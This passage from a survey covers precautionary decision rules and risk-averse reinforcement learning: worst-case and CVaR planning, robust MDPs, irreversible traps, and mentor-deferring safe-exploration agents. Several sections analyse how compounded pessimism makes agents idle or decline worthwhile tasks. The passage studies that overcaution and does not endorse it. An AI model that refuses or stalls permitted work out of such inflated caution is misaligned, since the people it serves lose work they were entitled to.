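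In 2003 Sunstein raised three objections to treating the precautionary principle as a worst-case rule. First, if its supporters mean such a rule, they should defend it openly. Second, the rule would direct money towards the least understood risks, because worst-case assumptions inflate them. Third, research often turns unknown probabilities into known ones, so gathering information can be better than preparing for the worst. He later accepted a limited version, the anti-catastrophe principle, which applies maximin to catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. It does not cover ordinary risks such as arsenic. When both options carry a catastrophe of unknown probability, it favours the option whose catastrophe would be less severe, and if the two would be equally bad, the options tie.

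Daniel Steel (2014) keeps a broader precautionary principle with three adjustable parts: how serious a harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution should follow. He requires every version to be consistent, meaning that it never recommends both taking and not taking the same precaution. He also requires efficiency, meaning that regulators choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. Regulators construct a version by choosing a safety target and then the weakest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

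Suppose the target in the arsenic case is that no policy should cause more than 20 deaths a year. If a bare scientific possibility is enough evidence, the principle is inconsistent because it rules out both limits, which could cause 112 and 28 deaths. The regulators therefore raise the standard of evidence. If the evidence that arsenic kills meets the new standard and the evidence that regulatory spending kills does not, the principle supports the lower limit.

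This avoids Sunstein's objection, since Steel discards any version that forbids everything. But the result depends on one side having better evidence, and the harm on that side may not be greater. If researchers study a new product more closely than the consequences of doing without it, the method will favour doing without it. If the evidence is equally good on both sides, no standard of evidence can separate the options, and the regulators have to change the target, perhaps to 50 deaths, which only the old limit exceeds. That means comparing the sizes of the harms, much as Sunstein recommends.

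Others read the principle procedurally, as a rule about which arguments count. On this reading of the Rio Declaration, uncertainty alone is not an acceptable argument for delay. The rule doesn't forbid any particular act, so it can't forbid all of them. Sunstein calls the rule sensible but a truism, though he also cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain. Steel adds that the rule excludes methods such as cost-benefit analysis when the probabilities they require are missing.

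Steel's formulation of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. This rule doesn't determine which precaution to take, or whether one is worth taking, but it can count against doing nothing. An untreated disease is a serious threat, so a regulator who withholds a drug only because its side effects are uncertain would seem to violate the rule.

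Some procedural rules can still lead to paralysis. Martin Peterson (2003) formulated one that removes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some floor. In the nuclear case, it could remove both options and leave the decision-maker with nothing to choose from.

### Trading the risk of catastrophe for ordinary gains

A precautionary rule can also compare options, for example by preferring whichever is less likely to end in catastrophe. Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to such a rule. If acting has a 1% chance of catastrophe and idling has a 2% chance, the rule favours acting. But the chooser must be able to judge which option is more likely to end in catastrophe, even without exact probabilities. Several philosophers have argued that these comparative rules fail because they conflict with other principles of reasonable choice.

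Peterson (2006) claimed to prove that the precautionary principle is incoherent. The simplest rule he considered prefers the option less likely to have a fatal outcome, meaning any outcome whose badness exceeds a threshold, and is indifferent if the likelihoods are equal. He combined it with the premise that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. Suppose two treatments each kill 1% of patients. One cures 40% and leaves 59% in pain, while the other cures 59% and leaves 40% in pain. The premise favours the second treatment, but the rule requires indifference. The contradiction comes entirely from the indifference clause, so a defender can drop that clause and let other considerations decide between equally safe options. Stewart (2024) strengthens Peterson's proof in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* but acknowledges that a defender might do this.

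Peterson also considered a more careful rule, under which the chooser prefers the option less likely to be fatal only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one is sufficiently more likely than the other. He argued against it with a premise he called Archimedean, which holds that some non-negligible increase in the chance of a fatal outcome can be exactly offset by a better chance of a good outcome rather than a mediocre one. He derived a contradiction from the rule, this premise, and the further assumptions that the chooser can rank all the options and respects a dominance condition.

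Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2017) rejected the trade-off premise because it assumes that fatal and non-fatal outcomes are comparable in value, which he thinks the precautionary principle denies. He also objected that the rule considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option, and that Peterson's framework excludes the cases where precaution matters most, in which nobody can list the outcomes or compare their likelihoods. Steel objected to the word "exactly" because someone who can only sort evidence into rough grades, such as "some" and "minimal", has no principled way to find the point at which a gain precisely offsets a risk.

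### Small steps that add up

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, answers Steel by weakening the premise. It now requires only that some gain at least offset an increase in the chance of catastrophe, not that the two balance exactly. He also drops the dominance condition, leaving transitivity, which requires that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. He adds a technical assumption that the chance of a catastrophe can in principle rise far enough to trigger the rule.

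An invented example shows how the conflict arises. Suppose a difference of one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe is enough to trigger the precautionary rule. Each plan in the table is slightly riskier than the one above it, but its gain is large enough to make up for the added risk.

| Plan | Chance of catastrophe | Compared with the plan above | Compared with A under the precautionary rule |
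|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | – | – |
| B | 1.4% | at least as good | no verdict |
| C | 1.8% | at least as good | no verdict |
| D | 2.2% | at least as good | worse |

By transitivity, D is at least as good as A. But D's risk is 1.2 points higher, so A is better under the precautionary rule. The chooser has to give up transitivity, the rule or the trade-offs. The actual proof uses only judgements about which outcomes are more likely, not numbers.

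The argument depends mostly on the trade-off premise, and rejecting that premise completely has a serious drawback. Someone who accepts no trade-offs must refuse even an enormous benefit if it brings any non-negligible increase in the risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson gives the example of artificial intelligence research, which he says most people support for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths, despite warnings that it could be catastrophic.

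However, his proof requires an acceptable trade-off to be available from every starting point, however high the risk already is. A defender of precaution could accept the steps to B and C but refuse the step to D whatever the gain. They would have to say that no gain justifies raising the risk by 0.4 percentage points from 1.8%, although smaller gains justified the same increase from 1.0% and 1.4%. This position resembles that of a regulator with a fixed limit on total risk, so it is less odd than it may seem.

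Stefánsson also examines a rule with a fixed limit, under which any option above the limit is worse than any option that isn't. He allows trade-offs except where the risk is already exactly at the limit. This rule is compatible with transitivity, but it can reject a combination of choices after approving each of them. Suppose the limit is 1% and each of three chemicals has an independent 0.4% chance of causing the same catastrophe. Each is acceptable alone, but together they bring the risk to about 1.2%, so the rule rejects the set. Stefánsson grants that this may not be an inconsistency, but it is a practical problem, because a regulator could not safely judge applications one at a time and would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever propose. The cost limits in constrained reinforcement learning have the same form, so a designer who checks each of a robot's tasks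 separately could approve a set of tasks that exceeds the limit.

Stewart's results address Boyer-Kassem's complaint that Peterson assumed too much. Stewart allows some likelihoods to be impossible to compare and does not require the chooser to rank the options, only to find at least one acceptable in any set. His trade-off premise requires just one pair of options in which one is sufficiently more likely to be fatal than the other and still acceptable. Peterson's more careful rule declares exactly such an option unacceptable, so the premise asserts an exception to the rule. The contradiction follows, and a defender of the rule must deny that any such exception exists, but the result gives little independent reason to think that one does.

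Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning in sequence instead. The chooser first keeps every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one credible probability distribution, and can then apply a cautious rule to the remaining options. In the earlier example, going out yields 10 on a normal day and −100 in a road accident, while staying at home yields 0. If the chance of an accident is at most 2%, going out is best under every credible probability, so only that option remains. If the chance could be as high as 15%, both options remain. Maxmin expected utility, used as the cautious rule, then favours staying at home, because the lowest expected value is −6.5 for going out and 0 for staying.

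### Inaction as one option among others

In that last case, the procedure favours staying at home because the example assumes that home is perfectly safe. If there is also a chance of up to 10% of a fire at home, as in the earlier example, the same procedure favours going out, even though the person's caution and the danger on the road are unchanged.

Sunstein and most of his critics agree on more than their dispute about paralysis suggests. Randall accepts that a precaution should not increase the overall level of threat. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines call for weighing the benefits and costs of "action or lack of action". Sunstein and these critics disagree about how to weigh the harms on each side, and about whether the result should still be called a precautionary principle.

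Stephen John (2007) argues that a government's duty not to harm its population is stronger than its duty to do good, so a decision that causes harm is worse than one that forgoes a benefit. If he is right, a regulator may give less weight to deaths that a delayed drug would have prevented than to deaths that an approved drug causes. But this doesn't reduce the number of deaths to expect from the delay, and the argument doesn't apply to harm that a precaution itself causes, such as illness from contaminated wells.

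Caution does not always mean inaction. Advocates of precaution wanted to change the arsenic limit, but with a new drug they want to withhold approval, which is the inactive choice. The effects of a regulator's inaction depend on the hazards already present, such as arsenic in the water or an untreated disease.

Doing nothing has a range of possible outcomes, each with its own probability, as any other option does. It may be the safest choice, as when a regulator keeps an unnecessary and poorly tested chemical off the market. But a decision-maker who gives it a guaranteed value of zero is making a factual claim that needs evidence. Someone who cannot estimate the risk of acting may be just as uncertain about the risk of waiting, and counting a wide range of possible harms for only one of the two can settle the choice before they apply any decision rule.

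## What theory says about worst-case planning over many steps

A robot crossing a warehouse makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and the value of each depends on what comes after it. If its planner adds a margin of caution at every step, the margins can compound until even the first step scores worse than staying put.

Most reinforcement learning methods handle long sequences by working backwards, from later situations to earlier ones. Q-learning, the standard example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. After each step it moves that estimate towards

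r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′.

Using the "max" means assuming that the agent will choose well later. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) show in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* that rewards and dangers therefore affect the value of earlier situations differently. A reward raises the value of every situation that leads to it. A danger that the agent can reliably avoid doesn't lower the value of earlier situations, because the best later action is to avoid it. In their example, pedestrians who can rely on traffic signals gain little or no extra protection from accidents by staying indoors.

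### Learning from the worst luck

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a worst-case counterpart called Q̂-learning. It replaces the usual update with

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ × max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) ).

The agent still assumes that it will choose well later, but it now expects the worst possible luck. Its estimates can only fall, so if an action succeeds 999 times and fails once, the estimate stays at the value of the failure however often the action succeeds afterwards.

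Suppose a robot walks ten steps alongside a cliff, and on each step there is a 1% chance that a gust pushes it one row closer to the edge. In the row next to the edge, one gust makes it fall, which has a 9.6% chance of happening during the walk. One row back it takes two gusts, with a chance of 0.43%, and two rows back it takes three, with a chance of 0.011%. Q̂-learning eventually scores all three paths as a fall. Only a path in the eleventh row from the edge or further back scores better, because ten steps allow at most ten gusts. If the detour takes more steps, the robot has to stay further away.

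García and Fernández report that Gaskett, who tested Q̂-learning on a simulated cliff, concluded that such extreme pessimism can do more harm than good. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Mihatsch and Neuneier call the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". Heger himself proposed a milder version in 1994, which ignores the worst returns if their total probability is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the robot could walk one row back from the edge, because the 0.43% chance of a fall would be ignored.

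### A weight between the best and worst next action

Gaskett's alternative, β-pessimistic Q-learning, values the next situation as

V(s′) = (1 − β) × (best action in s′) + β × (worst action in s′).

At β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. As β rises, the agent gives more weight to its own worst future choice. Heger's pessimism instead assumes that the agent chooses well but has bad luck.

A simple chain shows how far the pessimism spreads. The agent can move along a row of states towards a loss of 10, or leave from any state for a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. One step from the loss, the best action is to leave, worth 0, and the worst is to go on, worth −10, so the state is worth −10β. Two steps away, leaving is still worth 0 and going on leads to a state worth −10β, so this state is worth −10β². Each further step multiplies the value by β again, so a state k steps from the loss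 is worth −10β^k.

| Steps from the loss | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.31 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 10 |

At β = 0.5, the effect of a possible loss on the agent has almost vanished after ten steps, and at β = 1 it never fades. Discounting would weaken the effect slowly. With γ = 0.95 and β = 1, the agent would still count a loss of 6.3 ten steps away.

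Suppose the agent earns 1 point for entering the chain at a given state and can then leave for free. Entering always gains the agent 1 point if it then leaves. But at β = 0.5 the agent enters only if the state is at least 4 steps from the loss, and at β = 0.9 only if it is at least 22 steps away. At β = 1 it never enters.

The agent takes its highest-valued action at every step, so it would always leave in time, but it values each state as if it might not. Zorowitz and colleagues, who use Gaskett's rule to describe anxiety, stress that this assumption is false in their model.

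The same formula can also describe a real risk. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, interpret the weight β as the probability that an attacker takes control at the next step and chooses the worst action. If an attacker does take over with probability 0.5 at each step, 10 × 0.5^k is the correct expected loss and the agent is right to stay away. Whether the caution is a mistake therefore depends on how β compares with the real chance of losing control.

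Klima and colleagues prove that their learning methods converge to the best values under the chosen weight, and to the ordinary values as the weight goes to 0. The proof does not show that the chosen weight is right. They assume the agent knows or can estimate the probability of an attack. In the general version of their method, the designer can replace the attacker with a faulty component that acts at random, which is less pessimistic where only a few of the available actions are dangerous.

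β = 0.5 looks mild in the chain because the agent has to make a bad choice at every step to reach the loss. Much less is needed when the danger runs alongside the whole route. Suppose a corridor has ten cells, and in each one the agent can walk on, quit for 0, or step off an edge and lose 10. At β = 0.5 the agent values the corridor as if it had a one-half chance of stepping off in every cell, which leaves a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the end. It would enter only for a prize of more than 10,230. Even at β = 0.1, the prize would have to be more than about 18.7, although an agent that simply walks straight along the corridor runs no risk at all.

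This probably helps explain a result that García and Fernández report from Gaskett's experiments. At β = 0.5, his agent was as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, but it sometimes reached the goal, which the Q̂-learning agent never did.

*Balanced Q-learning* (2021) uses the same mixture of best and worst but adjusts the weight β during training, and proves that the method converges. The adjustment is meant to make value estimates more accurate. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to overstate the value of a situation and taking the minimum tends to understate it, so a suitable mixture can offset the two errors. Because β follows these errors, it gives the agent no lasting aversion to risk.

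### Planning over a set of possible worlds

Robust planning puts the pessimism in the agent's model of the world. A model gives the probability of each next situation after each action. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set of models, P, that might be true, and the agent solves

max over π of min over p in P of E[R under π and p].

Worst-case planning over many steps applies maxmin expected utility to a whole sequence of actions. The agent still averages over outcomes within each model, so an extreme run of gusts has little effect on its evaluation of a plan unless some model in the set makes that run likely.

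The result depends on how wide the set is. Suppose a crossing takes ten steps and gives a reward of 10 at the end, a disaster gives −100 and ends the run, and idling gives 0. The agent knows only that the chance of disaster per step is no higher than some limit. It crosses if that limit is below about 0.95% and idles otherwise. If the agent sets the limit from experience, again assuming the largest risk that would give a clean record at least a 5% chance, it needs 315 steps without a disaster before it will cross.

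When the set of models is too wide, the agent may have no acceptable plan. Suppose the designer accepts only plans with at most a 5% chance of disaster in every model. If the hazard of crossing is at most 0.4% per step, the chance of disaster over ten steps is at most 3.9%, so crossing is acceptable. If the set is widened to allow a hazard of 1% per step, the chance could be 9.6%, and crossing is no longer acceptable. Waiting may be unacceptable too, because if the robot is next to a busy loading bay where the hazard could be 0.6% per step, waiting ten steps carries up to a 5.8% chance of disaster. Without a limit on the chance of disaster, a wide enough set leads to a tie instead, as in the choice between going out and staying at home.

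Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the set small:

- Shrinking the set as data arrive. Mahajan and Seymour describe sets built from confidence regions around noisy estimates, which narrow with experience.
- Choosing the set's size for the guarantee it has to support. Petrik and Russel (2019) argued that ordinary confidence regions are larger than necessary, and used Bayesian inference to find smaller sets that give the same guarantee.
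- Staying close to a reference model. The designer admits only models within a fixed distance of the best estimate. Under one common measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the set can never contain a disaster that the reference model treats as impossible. Under another, the Wasserstein distance, it can.
- Listing the candidates. *Robust Q-Learning for finite ambiguity sets* (2024) gives a learning method for a finite list of models, which the designer could limit to the few failures that engineers consider realistic.
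- Linking the errors. A planner usually picks the worst model separately for each situation and action, an assumption called rectangularity, which lets it work backwards one step at a time. Mannor and colleagues (2012) instead limited how many parts of the model can be wrong at once. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2019) tied the errors to a small number of shared causes.

The last method can change the agent's decision. Suppose the ten-step crossing goes over ten tiles, exactly one of which is faulty, and stepping on that tile causes a disaster 5% of the time. The agent doesn't know which tile it is. The crossing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 wherever the fault lies, so the agent should cross. A rectangular planner considers each tile separately and assumes that each is the faulty one, so it calculates a 40% chance of disaster and a value of −34, and doesn't cross.

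All of these methods reduce over-caution by ruling out some possibilities, and the agent is unprotected if one of those possibilities turns out to be true. For example, an agent that assumes only one tile is faulty will underestimate the danger if two are.

### Applying CVaR once or at every step

Over many steps, CVaR can take two main forms. The designer can apply it once, to the return of the whole run:

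CVaRα(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ).

The designer can also re-apply it at every step, so that the agent takes the CVaR of the next reward plus the cautious value of everything after it:

CVaRα(r₁ + CVaRα(r₂ + … + CVaRα(rₙ))).

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, call these precommitted and nested CVaR. The two agree at both extremes of α but can lead to very different behaviour in between.

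An agent that applies CVaR once, at the start, can choose a plan that looks wrong halfway through. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, the agent has a 90% chance of finishing with 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a junction, where it can take a certain 0 or a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2. At α = 0.1, the plan to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 from the start, and the plan to take the 0 has a CVaR of 0. But at the junction, the gamble has a CVaR of −2 at the same α, so an agent that recalculated there would abandon its plan. To keep to the plan, it has to switch to α = 1 at the junction, because the outcomes that pass through the junction already make up the whole worst tenth.

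Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that optimizing the CVaR of the total return doesn't split into a separate CVaR problem for each step, and that the best policy usually depends on how the run has gone so far. Re-applying CVaR at each step avoids both difficulties, so the agent can work backwards as in Q-learning, and a plan that is best at the start remains best later.

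The drawback is that this caution compounds over the steps. Gagne and Dayan extend the junction example so that a series of further unlucky events, each with a 10% chance, can end in a loss of 5. The probability of this loss from the start is 1 in 10,000. At α = 0.1, the bad branch makes up exactly the worst tenth of outcomes at each stage, so the agent values the risky route at −5 from the start and chooses a certain loss of 4 instead. Doubling α to 0.2 would halve the loss each time it passes back a stage, and by the same arithmetic the risky route would then score about 0.7.

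They also simulated a small grid in which the agent starts at the top left. It receives 3 for reaching the goal on the right, −2 for quitting by the left exit, and −15 for falling off the bottom into lava. Any move may slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At α = 0.18, the agent that applied CVaR a single time headed for the goal from every square, even right beside the lava. The agent that re-applied it at every step quit at the start. An agent that recalculated the CVaR of its remaining return at each square set out for the goal but turned back after slipping. The three behaved more alike at much higher or lower values of α, so the form of CVaR matters most at moderate levels of caution.

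Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of losing 1 point at each of ten steps, can lose more than once, and uses α = 0.05. Each step alone has a CVaR loss of 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, so re-applying CVaR at every step gives a total of 2.0. Applying CVaR once gives the average loss over the worst 5% of whole runs, which is about 1.09. Nearly all of those runs contain exactly one loss, and a few contain two or more.

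| | Average loss | CVaR applied once | CVaR re-applied at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses add up, 10 steps | 0.10 | 1.09 | 2.0 |
| Losses add up, 100 steps | 1.00 | 3.4 | 20 |
| First loss ends the run, 10 steps | 0.096 | 1 | 0.89 |

The gap widens with the length of the task, because bad luck at one step tends to be offset by ordinary luck at others. Applying CVaR once accounts for this, but re-applying it treats the hazard as 20% at every step, much as the rectangular planner treats every tile as faulty. If the agent also earned 0.1 points per step, a 100-step task would be worth 10 − 3.4 = 6.6 with CVaR applied once and 10 − 20 = −10 with CVaR re-applied. With the same α and the same environment, the agent would do the task in the first case and idle in the second.

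If the first loss ends the run, the order reverses. About 9.6% of runs contain a loss, so every run in the worst 5% has one, and applying CVaR once gives a loss of exactly 1. Applying it at every step raises the effective chance of a loss to 20% per step. The chance of getting through ten steps without a loss is then 0.8^10, or 11%, which gives an expected loss of 0.89, so neither form is always the more cautious.

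When the loss is exactly 1, the agent that applies CVaR once also gives every route with more than a 5% chance of loss the same score, so it can't tell a six-step route from a ten-step one. The agent that re-applies CVaR at each step scores them 0.74 and 0.89, so it would at least choose the shorter route.

### How risk aversion slows learning

Cautious objectives depend on rare outcomes, which take many runs to learn about. When CVaR applies once to the whole run, engineers often train with policy gradients, which adjust the policy after each batch of runs to raise its score. Luo and Delage point out that this method learns only from the worst fraction α of each batch, so at α = 0.05 it discards 950 of every 1,000 runs. They add an objective that learns the individual quantiles in the tail and can use every run. CVaR is the average of those quantiles, so the target stays the same. In their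 experiments, the agent needed fewer runs than with CVaR policy gradients alone.

Re-applying CVaR at each step can require much more data, because a plan's value can depend on very rare outcomes. In Gagne and Dayan's extended example, the loss of 5 that decides the choice occurs about once in 10,000 runs. More generally, if the agent considers only the worst fraction α of outcomes at each of n steps, an outcome with probability α^n can determine the value of the whole plan. At α = 0.05, that outcome occurs in one run in 8,000 after three steps and one in 3.2 million after five.

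The best-known theorems on this cost concern a different objective, the entropic risk measure:

−(1/θ) × ln E[exp(−θR)].

The number θ sets how risk-averse the agent is. For small θ, the score is close to the average return minus θ/2 times the variance. For larger θ, the exponential makes big losses dominate the score. Suppose θ = 1 and the agent can lose 1 point at each of ten steps. A 1 in 22,000 chance of losing all 10 points lowers the average return by less than 0.0005 but lowers the entropic score by about 0.69. The agent therefore needs tens of thousands of runs to score a policy accurately, because it has to find out whether such an event can happen. With twenty steps, a chance of about 1 in 485 million of losing all 20 points has the same effect on the score.

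Fei and colleagues (2020) measured learning speed by how far a learner's total score over training falls short of the best policy's. They gave two algorithms whose shortfall grows only with the square root of training time, multiplied by a factor exponential in both θ and the length of a run. They also proved that no algorithm with square-root growth can avoid an exponential factor in every environment. Both algorithms explore optimistically, trying actions whose risk-adjusted value might be high, so a risk-averse objective doesn't have to mean timid exploration. In 2021 they improved the guarantee so that the exponent grows with the length of a run rather than its square.

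*Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) extends this kind of result to tasks with no fixed end. The agent re-applies the entropic measure at every step and learns from a simulator that it can query in any situation. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with θ/(1 − γ), where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this. Applying the entropic measure once or at every step gives the same score without discounting, but different scores with it. The paper uses the step-by-step form because it lets the agent work backwards and makes such guarantees possible. Theorists often study the form of caution that builds up over steps partly because it is easier to prove results about.

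The lower bounds describe the hardest environments, not typical ones. An agent that encounters danger often, or can practise near it in a simulator, may learn much faster. The guarantees also assume that the agent can restart after each run or sample, so a disaster reduces its return but never stops it from learning.

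## What theory says about learning when some mistakes are permanent

Suppose an agent has two unmarked buttons. One gives 1 point at every press. The other gives nothing, and after a single press of it, neither button will ever give points again. If the agent presses a button at random, it has a 50% chance of permanently losing the ability to earn points. It can also leave both alone, which is harmless, but if it always does so, it will never earn any.

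A cleverer strategy doesn't help. Until the first press, a world with the trap on the left looks the same as a world with the trap on the right. Suppose the designer wants the chance of ruin to be at most 5% in both worlds. The agent's chance of pressing the left button first can then be at most 5%, and so can its chance of pressing the right one first. It therefore finds the useful button at most 5% of the time and earns at most 5% of the available points. With a limit of 1%, it earns at most 1%.

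*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a similar pair of mirror-image environments, where every algorithm must do badly in at least one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent needs information from somewhere else, such as a label on the buttons or a person who knows which is which.

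### Regret and the usual ways around traps

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret over T steps:

Regret(T) = E[reward of the best policy over T steps] − E[reward of the agent over T steps].

This applies Savage's idea of regret to a whole course of learning. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. With the two buttons, pressing one at random gives an expected regret of about T/2, and pressing neither gives T. Both grow in proportion to T, and no algorithm can guarantee less than T/2 in both worlds.

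Most theorems about regret assume that traps don't exist. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) explains that in tasks with no fixed end, guaranteeing that regret grows slowly requires some condition on how situations connect, for example that the agent can get from any situation to any other by following some policy. Other theorems let the agent start again. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) allows for dead ends, but assumes that an agent that enters one incurs a penalty and can then reset.

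Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for sufficiently general trap-free settings eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested this in simulated control tasks by gradually making a hazard harder to escape. All the methods that learned without resets got stuck in it, including several designed for safety, while learners with resets kept improving. Some methods had learned a policy for returning to safety, but it failed once the hazard's pull exceeded the force the agent could apply.

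Theorists can also measure regret from the agent's current state. By this measure, an agent that has pressed the wrong button has no further regret, because nothing it could do from there would earn more. Plaut and colleagues reject this standard for high-stakes uses, since a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

### Exploring enough to become optimal

Even that lenient standard can be dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents whose expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from their current position in every environment a computer could simulate. They prove that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An agent is incapacitated, in their sense, if after some point it never again has a recognisable opportunity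 to cause its own destruction. They argue that incapacitation would be a huge loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world, because so many useful things can also be dangerous.

Suppose the agent has tried a course of action a hundred times and intends never to try it again. The proof relies on the fact that the agent can't rule out an environment in which the next attempt brings the maximum reward forever. To be optimal in that environment too, it has to make the attempt. The same reasoning applies after every failure, so the agent tries everything infinitely often. If one course of action carries a 0.1% chance of destruction each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. Making the attempts less and less often only delays the agent's destruction.

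The theorem assumes that the agent's actual environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring. It puts no bound on when the disaster happens, which could be long after the agent has finished its work. It also applies only to agents that must do well in every environment a computer could simulate, so a designer who accepts less than that can avoid the result.

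### Agents that stop exploring

An agent that weighs the downsides of exploring may stop exploring too early. AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Hutter, starts with a prior (a set of initial probabilities) over every environment that a computer could simulate. It updates these probabilities from experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward, but it is not optimal in the sense above.

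Cohen and colleagues illustrate why with a much simpler agent of the same kind. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. At the start, B has a 25% chance of already giving 1. With γ = 0.9, trying B once and then keeping whichever action is better is worth 0.5875, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. Always choosing A is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. If it tries B at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that B will never give 1 rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. The agent then stays with A for ever, even if B starts giving 1 at step 101. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what exploration can lead to.

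A bad prior can prevent exploration from the start. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that any policy a computer could carry out, even a nearly idle one, has a prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. As long as the agent follows the policy, this world and the ordinary one predict the same observations, so no experience can shift the weight between them.

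Suppose an agent gives the punishing world 10 times the weight of the ordinary world, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If deviating earns 0 in the punishing world, its expected reward is at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it earns the maximum in the ordinary world. An agent that expects to average more than 0.1 by idling will therefore keep idling. It will deviate only if it expects almost no reward from idling, as when idling earns exactly 0.

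Leike and Hutter chose this prior to show how much AIXI's behaviour depends on its starting beliefs, and their result doesn't show that a reasonable prior would have the same effect. But the agent updates its beliefs correctly, so better reasoning would not fix its behaviour. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy. If the world contains traps, though, an agent that explores enough to correct any false fear will also try the actions that are traps.

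### Pessimism with a mentor

An agent that can't explore safely might rely on someone else to explore for it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and earlier agents that explored for themselves.

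Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with worst-case planning. Their agent builds a set of world models, adding the most probable first, until the set covers, say, 95% of its belief. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set. This resembles the robust planning described earlier, except that the agent's own beliefs determine the set of models. A higher percentage includes more models, and so more ways for an untried action to go wrong.

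Such an agent would tend to avoid anything new, so it needs a rule for when to defer to the mentor. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its pessimistic value is 0, the lowest possible. Every policy then has the same worst-case value, so without the mentor the choice would be left to chance or to a programmer's default.

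Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to 0. They also prove that, for a chosen class of events, the designer can set the percentage high enough that the agent will very probably never be the first to cause one. The designer doesn't have to list the bad events in advance. The results assume that the agent's beliefs include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The agent also has to perform a calculation that is intractable in general.

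*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a very large loss. After a long run of high rewards, the agent could gain little by trying something new and could lose a great deal. Suppose it expects 0.9 from carrying on, a new plan might earn 1, and the possible loss is 1,000. It would try the plan only if it put the chance of the loss below about 1 in 10,000. The agent maximises ordinary expected reward, so its caution comes entirely from the range of rewards it considers possible. When its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over until its confidence returns. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often.

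They prove that the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at all but a vanishing fraction of steps, and that its own policy never causes a simply describable event before a mentor has. The fraction of steps where the agent does worse can shrink slowly, however. With the schedule they use in their proof and γ = 0.99, the random takeovers alone would leave mentors in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and still about 26% around step one billion.

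### When to ask and how often

An agent that asks for help at every step is safe but never becomes independent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how rarely it can ask. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus the agent's, and this total regret has to shrink to 0 as T grows.

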